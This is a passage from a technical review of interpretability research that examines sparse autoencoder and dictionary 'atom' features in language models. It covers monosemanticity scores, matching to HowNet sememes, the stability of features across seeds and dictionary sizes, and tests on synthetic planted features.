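
They summarise this result as "Stable atoms are more monosemantic", but q* scores a whole dictionary. The correlation shows that dictionaries with a higher q* tend to contain clearer units, but not which units within a dictionary are clear, or that separating one unit better from the others would make its meaning clearer.

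Sparsity could explain much of the correlation. The number of active entries affects both q* and how many inputs each unit responds to, and a unit that responds to fewer inputs has fewer chances to mix meanings. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, the TopK dictionaries had 50 active entries per token and used about 35,000 of their entries. An independent calculation gives an average of more than 400 tokens for each used entry. The BiJumpReLU dictionaries used about 202,000 entries and probably had no more than eight active at once, for an average of at most 12 tokens each.

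The scoring rule adds to this advantage because the lowest possible score is higher when there are fewer inputs. Ten unrelated inputs score 0.1, two score 0.5, and a single input always scores 1. BiJumpReLU units had an average of 12 or fewer inputs, so many may well have had fewer than ten.

Hu and colleagues left the TopK dictionaries with 20 active entries out of the correlation, but these could help separate the explanations. They have a much higher q* than the dictionaries with 50, and rating their units would show whether units become clearer when only the sparsity changes. Comparing units that respond to equal numbers of inputs would remove the advantage of short lists.

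### The atoms for Beijing

The atoms that Hu and colleagues listed for Beijing in early layers of Gemma 2 2B show what the ratings mean. The last column below gives independent scores based on their rule, with names grouped by type.

| Layer | Names that activate the atom | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shanghai, Beijing | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | Beijing, Seoul, 1 Maccabees, Ulysses Dove | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | Moscow, Beijing, Canberra, Pyongyang | 4 of 4 |
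| 2 | Beijing, Ivan Koloff, Olinto Cristina | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Beijing, Tarnobrzeg Voivodeship, Yakuza, Longs Peak, Jeep Wrangler | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | Shanghai, Beijing, Guangzhou, Macau, Hong Kong, Chongqing, Shenzhen, Wuhan | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | Beijing, Cadbury | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | Beijing, Holycross-Ballycahill GAA | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | Beijing | 1 of 1 |

Some of these atoms have an obvious meaning, such as large Chinese cities. Others combine Beijing with a chocolate maker or an Irish sports club. By an independent count, 18 of the 34 atoms include at least one name that doesn't fit the rest. The dictionaries containing these atoms have near-perfect R² and q* scores, so such scores do not guarantee that a unit has one recognisable meaning.

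The rule can also produce generous scores for short lists. The atom for Beijing, Ivan Koloff and Olinto Cristina scores 0.67 because two of the three names are people, although it is hard to say what the atom represents.

Early layers of a small model may be the worst place to look, because Hu and colleagues found that ratings rose with model size and were generally higher in deeper layers. Their best example is an atom in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B that responds to Honolulu, two of its former mayors, the word "aloha", the volcano Mauna Kea, the ship USS Honolulu and several other names connected with Hawaii.

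Even this atom's score depends on what counts as a group. GPT-5.2, which rated the atoms, was instructed to look for names that refer to the same type of real-world concept. Only five of the nine names listed are places, so they don't all share a type, but all nine are about Hawaii, and that shared topic is surely the better description.

Hu and colleagues drew units at random, but only from those activated by a hand-picked set of mostly famous names, including "Google Maps" and "Vladimir Putin". Because each prompt was a bare name, the ratings also don't show whether a unit that responds to "Beijing" alone would still respond when Beijing appears in a news report or a travel guide. It would have to do so to keep the same meaning across texts.

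### Matching atoms to human concepts

Clear meanings need not match the categories people use. Hu and colleagues found that few atoms matched sememes, the elements of meaning in HowNet. They used 2,135 sememes, each with a list of words and phrases that experts had assigned to it, and searched the atoms from every layer for the one whose activating entries best matched each list.

The best single atom was usually fairly precise but covered only about a quarter of the list. Counting an entry as covered if it activated any of a group of atoms raised recall to nearly 1.

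| Model | Best single atom: precision, recall, F1 | Combination: precision, recall, F1 | Average number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69, 0.23, 0.31 | 0.69, 0.99, 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.71, 0.99, 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62, 0.27, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.95, 0.78 | 58 |

The improvement in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks for Hu and colleagues' view that the model combines atoms into human concepts, because they built the combinations to raise F1. For each sememe, they kept up to 4,000 atoms for which at least half of the activating entries were on the list. They then repeatedly added whichever atom raised F1 the most, up to a limit of 800. They also chose the cut-off and the limit that gave the best F1.

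A search like this can succeed even if the atoms have nothing to do with the concept. If every entry had its own atom, some combination of atoms would match any list perfectly, including a list of random words. The search also had a very large pool to draw from, around 3.4 million candidate atoms for Gemma 2 2B. There were about 147,000 atoms for each of the 26 layers, and about 90% of them were active at least once.

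Hu and colleagues checked whether the search could explain the result. They found almost no correlation between F1 and how widely the chosen atoms were spread across layers. This makes it unlikely that drawing on more layers inflated the scores, but it doesn't show how well the search would do on a meaningless list. They don't report a direct control, which would run the same search on random lists of the same sizes and compare the F1 scores.

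How close the atoms come to listing stored examples seems to vary by sememe. For "district", 49 atoms from Gemma 2 2B recovered 1,074 of the 1,076 entries and added only 36 others, so the average atom must respond to at least 22 entries, far too many for a list of stored examples. For "bacteria", it took 109 atoms to recover 370 entries, with 49 wrong additions. That is about four entries per atom, which is much closer to listing the members one by one.

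Some of the success with "district" may be due to the word itself, which appears in many district names. Several entries that the atoms from Gemma 2 9B missed, such as Mentougou and Nangang, do not contain it. Atoms that respond to the word "district" would produce this pattern without representing the concept.

HowNet also contains mistakes. For "Malawi", two atoms recovered all eight entries and added "Kwacha", the name of Malawi's currency. Hu and colleagues judged that HowNet had omitted it, and they found many similar cases.

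A unit can be meaningful even if it matches a human category poorly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and shows that finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit can produce different pairings. For example, the atom for eight large Chinese cities would be a poor detector for "city" because it misses nearly all cities, but "large Chinese cities" describes it perfectly. This atom would score low on the HowNet test, which measures only how well atoms match concepts chosen in advance.

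## Retraining and resizing the dictionary

A learned feature can have a clear meaning and still be an accident of training. An SAE starts from random weights generated from a number called a seed, and a researcher chooses how many entries its dictionary will have. If changing the seed or the dictionary size produces different features, the features partly reflect those choices.

### Matching features from two runs

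The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule matches each feature to the most similar one in the other dictionary. A stricter rule pairs features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose two features in the first run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the same feature in the second run, and neither is similar to any other feature there. The simple rule matches both to that feature, but one-to-one pairing has to match one of them to a dissimilar feature.

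In practice the two rules match nearly the same features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. The threshold for calling two features the same matters more. Most of these studies use a similarity of 0.7, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did when they matched features to neurons. A match at 0.7 almost never happens by chance, but the standard is loose, because at that similarity one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the number of features counted as recurring fell in every SAE design they tested, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same.

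Averaging the similarities avoids the need for a threshold but hides how they vary. An average of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.8, or that four fifths have perfect counterparts and the rest have a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of recurring features would be 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. With a threshold of 0.9, it would be 0% in the first case and still 80% in the second.

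### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

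Training more SAEs uncovers more of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline in this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one SAE however many were trained.

Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. The feature assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list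 of those the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They argue that researchers should routinely test SAEs for consistency across runs, because otherwise each new run requires its own labels and any circuit built from its features is hard to replicate. They measure consistency by pairing features one to one across runs and averaging the absolute similarities. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries, trained on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, scored 0.80.

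This score is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Song and colleagues used dictionaries that were half as large and came from a different site in the model, ignored the encoder in their comparison, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, but many of those pairs fell below the usual threshold of 0.7.

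Within that average, rare features matched their partners much less closely than common ones. In one comparison, the 127 rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would therefore be relying on the features least likely to recur. Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. When a language model rated how closely the explanations of paired features agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

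*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction error. It estimates that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. However, the results above show how much such a figure depends on the matching rule and the dictionary.

### What changes with the type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the runs.

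They then compared several designs on the same layer.

| SAE design | Average active entries | R² | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity. In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed activations better tended to have fewer stable features. Increasing the number of active entries in a TopK SAE also led to fewer stable features, as Paulo and Belrose had found. The exact percentages are less certain than they appear in the table, because Gerasimov and colleagues elsewhere give 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for a TopK SAE trained on the same layer with the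 same dictionary size.

The ranking conflicts with that of Song and colleagues, who found TopK SAEs more consistent than ordinary ReLU SAEs. They attribute the low ReLU score to a large group of rarely active features. Gerasimov and colleagues may have avoided this problem by using an extra loss to bring inactive features back into use. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, so most of the evidence favours ReLU for consistency.

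As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK SAEs fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

A control experiment suggests that recurrence reflects something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though many features still received explanations with high scores. Measuring recurrence therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not.

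### When a subspace recurs but its directions do not

Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of explanations of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable features thus tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable features more often respond to how words work together.

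However, the unstable features are not just noise. Although their individual directions rarely recur, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy a similar region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

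The highest similarity between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet each set consists of three perpendicular directions and can describe every point in the same three-dimensional space. Training for sparsity would favour the first set if the activations usually lay along its directions, but would favour neither if they were spread evenly through the space.

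Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself better than chance.

If the same thing happens in language models, the subspace is a better candidate for a basic unit than any single direction within it. Two researchers with different dictionaries could agree on how much of an activation lies in the subspace but disagree about which features are active. An edit to the whole subspace would also work the same way under either dictionary, whereas switching off one feature might have no equivalent in the other dictionary.

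The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example because the subspace there is large. The unstable features have an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, of about 59% to 65% of the 768 available. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture, on average, about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some agreement between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

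They had more success combining runs. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. It did slightly worse on two SAEBench tests of whether features isolate a concept, but Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both tests too unreliable to use for comparing SAEs.

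### Neighbour crowding

Training 96 SAEs to find out which features recur takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict recurrence from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 entries on the third of six layers in Pythia 70M, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. They trained all nine SAEs on the same billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs with the same sparsity, and as unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded features that matched in only one of those runs and features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens.

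| Active entries | Stable share of all features | Prediction from six statistics | Prediction from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

The prediction scores are AUROCs, which give the probability that the predictor ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The collapse at 256 active entries comes partly from the 69% of features that were never active, but even among those that were active, only about 16% were stable.

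The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. With 64 active entries, it had an AUROC of 0.816, averaged over the three seeds. The other five statistics had AUROCs of 0.802 (how much the feature improves reconstruction), 0.780 (its average strength when active), 0.614 (the length of its encoder vector), 0.610 (how often it is active) and 0.545 (its encoder bias). All six together reached 0.869. Removing crowding lowered this by 0.032, about as much as removing average strength.

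Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would allow more alternatives. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that get many entries in every run, and that isolated features may be accidents of a particular seed.

Two checks suggest that features in crowded regions don't match more often simply because they have more chances to match something. First, the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No feature then reached the threshold, so they labelled the closest matches as stable instead, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501). Second, the activity of a stable feature and its counterpart had a median correlation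 of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidate. The correlation between counterparts was highest in the most crowded regions, at 0.95.

Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a crowded feature does not merely match some arbitrary direction in a recurring subspace. That is convincing for stable features, but the check does not cover unstable features, the ones Gerasimov and colleagues wanted to explain.

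The predictor also works on other models. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, within about 0.01 of predictors trained on those models. On GPT-2 Small it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor trained on GPT-2. Using labels from five seeds instead of three raised the score for crowding alone from 0.812 to 0.857.

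In these dictionaries, the features with the closest neighbours were the most likely to recur, so a dictionary with smaller overlaps is not necessarily more repeatable. This complicates the case for nearly perpendicular units made by Hu and colleagues, who regard large overlaps as a defect because they can make descriptions ambiguous.

Lim and colleagues point out that giving every run the same data in the same order probably makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures may also overstate how many features would reappear if the whole process were repeated with new data.

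### Splitting and stitching

Changing the size of the dictionary can replace features even when changing the seed has little effect. In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one general feature in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

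Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any dictionary size gives units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries, and also used Gemma Scope SAEs of two sizes.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is $5d + 2e$ and the smaller SAE has only the direction $d$. It returns $5d$, for a squared error of 4. Adding an entry for $e$ reduces the error to 0, so that entry contributes new information. Adding a second copy of $d$ gives $10d$ and raises the error to 29, because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. They called entries that reduce the error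 novel latents and entries that raise it reconstruction latents.

Testing every combination of entries would take too long, so entries were sorted by their highest similarity to anything in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, entries with a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction. For Gemma Scope the threshold was 0.4, so the 0.7 threshold does not apply generally.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had a higher error on text where this entry was active (3.29) than on other text (2.70). Adding all 657 entries to the smaller SAE reduced its overall error by almost 10%.

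Leask and colleagues could then turn the smaller SAE into the larger one by swapping the remaining entries for their counterparts, a group at a time. They repeated this with dictionaries of up to 12,288 entries. Each larger dictionary contained information that the previous one had missed, so the smaller ones were incomplete. When two dictionaries were the same size, 94% of features had a close counterpart. Changing the size of these ReLU SAEs therefore affected their features much more than retraining did.

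### Taking the entries apart

To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them on average to describe each of the 49,152 original directions. For example, it broke down the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

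The researchers checked these breakdowns by showing GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-SAE's active entries and asking which of five original features they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-SAE's entries also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. This similarity supports the view that large dictionaries combine features that smaller ones list separately, as the nine-entry dictionary of coloured shapes does.

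The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are only partial. This is still much more than chance would produce, since an independent estimate suggests that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction in 768 dimensions, though a trained dictionary would do somewhat better. The original features clearly share components, but the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

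### Nested dictionaries

The larger dictionary's units could still be right even though they share components. A model could represent Einstein with a general direction for scientists, another for Germany and a third that is specific to Einstein. "Scientist" and "Einstein" could then both be real features at different levels of a hierarchy, with each dictionary size showing mainly one level. Alternatively, the training objective could be at fault, because it rewards using one specific entry in place of several general ones.

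Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective to test this. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has a series of dictionaries inside one another. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ entries, the main part of the loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}_{m_1}\|^2 + \|x-\hat{x}_{m_2}\|^2 + \dots + \|x-\hat{x}_{m_n}\|^2$$

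where $m_1$ is the smallest size and $m_n$ the full dictionary. The early entries have to reconstruct every activation without help from later ones, so they need to be general. For the coloured shapes, a first group of six combination entries would leave three of the nine combinations without an entry. Three colours and three shapes cover all nine. Later entries can add detail, but the early ones must still work without them.

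The problem appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 entries had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 entries, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature had absorbed the name. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE had the same problem, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the general features intact. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better at detecting and removing concepts, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their performance on these tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse.

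General features can therefore survive in a large dictionary, and they disappear from ordinary SAEs at least partly because of how researchers train those SAEs. This weakens the argument that changing the dictionary's size must change the units. It does not show that the units are unique, because researchers still choose the nested sizes or the rule for sampling them, which influences which features count as general.

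Nesting also does not ensure that the same useful features appear in every run, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. In Song and colleagues' comparison, a Matryoshka SAE was less consistent than TopK.

### Neurons in retrained models

Identifying neurons doesn't require a dictionary, so anyone who examines the same model will find the same ones. Testing whether they recur means retraining the model itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained with different random seeds. The researchers could not compare directions because separate models have no common coordinates, so they recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in the other models that were active on the same tokens.

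Among thousands of neurons, some will correlate fairly well by chance. To correct for this, the researchers also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the best of these correlations from the neuron's best match. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8 would not qualify if its best correlations with the random mixtures averaged 0.4.

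Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, some to whether the previous token contained a comma, and others to medical text or places in Canada. The later *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models during training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages.

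Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. But it isn't directly comparable to the 42% of SAE features that Paulo and Belrose found in both runs. Their SAEs were trained on the same model, which made the same features more likely to recur, while the neurons came from models trained separately from scratch. The two studies also used different tests for a match. A second analysis of the same model, which is an easier test, would find 100% of the same neurons.

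Someone studying a particular model needs units that a second analysis of it would also find. Reusing labels or circuits on a new model requires units that recur in both models, and few neurons do.

### Would atoms come back?

None of these studies tested atoms, and it is unclear whether anyone has retrained a dictionary of atoms with a new seed and matched its entries to the original's. Hu and colleagues' stability score is not such a test, because it concerns descriptions within one fixed dictionary.

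Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that connects the two. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size each allow only one description of an activation with $K$ active atoms, and both exactly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied set of activations with $K$ atoms each. The dictionaries must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their atoms. This is the best theoretical reason to expect atoms to recur, since trained dictionaries come close to meeting both conditions.

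The theorem's guarantee requires a great deal of data, however. It uses a set of

$$K\binom{M}{K}^2$$

descriptions for a dictionary of $M$ entries. With 36,864 entries and nine active at a time, this is about $10^{72}$, whereas Hu and colleagues had about 20,000 names. Much less data may be enough in practice. For a dictionary of 16 entries with three active, the formula gives 940,800, but Song and colleagues recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 examples.

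The SAE experiments also give mixed evidence on whether atoms would recur after retraining. Atoms use few active entries, which made TopK features more likely to recur, but their dictionaries are large and their training sets small. In Lim and colleagues' runs with 64 active entries, 15% of the features they could classify were stable after training on 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion.

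A direct test would need to change the training data as well as the seed. If the dictionary had only stored the names it was trained on, the same atoms could reappear whenever researchers retrained it on those names. Training two dictionaries on separate samples of names would show whether the atoms reflect the model or only the sample.

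## Tests where the right answer is known

No one has a list of the features in a production model, so a dictionary may be wrong even if every run produces it. Researchers can check a method more directly by building activations from features they chose, by randomising part of the system to see whether the scores fall, or by studying a concept whose structure they know, such as the cycle of weekdays.

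### Superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues gave a small network five features of different importance, which it had to compress into two dimensions and then recover with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

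These layouts would fail Hu and colleagues' condition for unique descriptions. Opposite directions have an overlap of 1 in magnitude, the largest possible, and corners of the pentagon that are not neighbours have an overlap of 0.81. The network still works because its features are never negative and rarely occur together. If a language model stores features this way, a BiJumpReLU SAE could describe an opposite pair with one entry, positive for one feature and negative for the other. That entry would be polysemantic if the features were unrelated.

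The experiments show that superposition can happen and that sparsity encourages it. They are much weaker evidence of how features are arranged inside a language model, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a different training objective can favour one large block of overlapping features over small polygons, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

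### How a correlated pair gets mixed

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used planted features to test SAEs with too few entries. It found that these SAEs mix correlated features together, because reconstructing two features roughly can give a lower error than reconstructing one exactly.

Suppose $d_1$ is a direction for animals and $d_2$ a direction for dogs, at right angles and each of length 1. The activation is $d_1$ in 30% of cases (an animal that is not a dog), $d_1 + d_2$ in 10% (a dog) and zero otherwise. The SAE has one entry and no constant term. Its entry points along

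$$u = \cos\theta\, d_1 + \sin\theta\, d_2$$

and it rebuilds each activation by projecting it onto $u$. The average squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

An entry that represents only animals has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07 and the entry is $0.96\,d_1 + 0.29\,d_2$. Training therefore favours an animal entry with some dog mixed in. Its strength is 0.96 for other animals and 1.25 for dogs, and using it to add "animal" to an activation also adds a little "dog". A penalty on the number of active entries cannot correct this, since the entry is active in the same 40% of cases with or without the dog component.

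Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single entry on several versions of this problem.

| How the two features occur | What the entry learns |
|---|---|
| Independently | The first feature only |
| The second only with the first | The first plus some of the second |
| Together more often than chance | The same mixture, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Together less often than chance | The first minus some of the second |

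With two entries, the SAE learned both features correctly in the last two cases. When the second feature occurred only with the first, adding a second entry led to absorption instead. A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but can increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct everything with few entries. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss improved some benchmark scores, but no single weighting removed both problems.

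To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 entries to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. If an old entry had contained part of a feature that now had its own entry, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old entries moved along the new directions, compared with their movement along 64 random directions. The movement was greatest in dictionaries of 4,096 entries or fewer, but it was still above the random level at 65,536. One new entry responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the old entry that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

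### The wrong number of active entries

A dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong features if too few entries are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active entries but let the number vary between activations. When that average was set to 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, many entries were still correct, but at 5, every entry was a mixture of features.

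With 5 active entries each, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and an SAE built from the planted features had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by R² would have rejected the correct one. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, the researchers initialised an SAE with the correct directions and allowed it 1.8 active entries, but training moved it away from those directions.

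In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs identified known concepts best when about 200 entries were active. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and Hu and colleagues' 2025 atoms used 8 to 10. If an activation contains about 200 features, a description with ten entries can be accurate only if each entry combines many features. Bare names may need fewer features than running text, but probably no more than about eight of the 2026 atoms for Wikipedia text were active at once. Using fewer active entries raises q*, so a high q* could be a sign that entries combine many features. The figure of 200 is inferred from how well the SAEs identified labelled concepts and is not a count of features.

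Overlaps are more informative when scored separately from sparsity. In the toy model, the average overlap between entries was lowest at the correct setting and rose on either side. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that large overlaps can be a defect. On real activations the minimum was sometimes broad, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low.

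### Larger sets of planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK entry.

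In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs had an R² of about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is a hard test because there are so many directions in only 100 dimensions. The average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.35, according to an independent estimate. The planted dictionary would have a q* of only about 0.2 by the earlier formula for random directions, so a researcher who looked for a high q* would reject the correct units.

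Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and less crowded test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have the same average overlap. Many features form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever, and some tend to occur together. They trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer entries than the model has features.

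They then tested each entry as a detector for the planted feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had not isolated.

The results also show that better reconstruction alone is not a reason to prefer a more powerful encoder. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one entry at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, had the highest R² but were poor at recovering the planted features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, R² rose further while recovery got worse. The extra flexibility let these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that a stronger encoder gave features that were easier to explain, so the effect may depend on the encoder.

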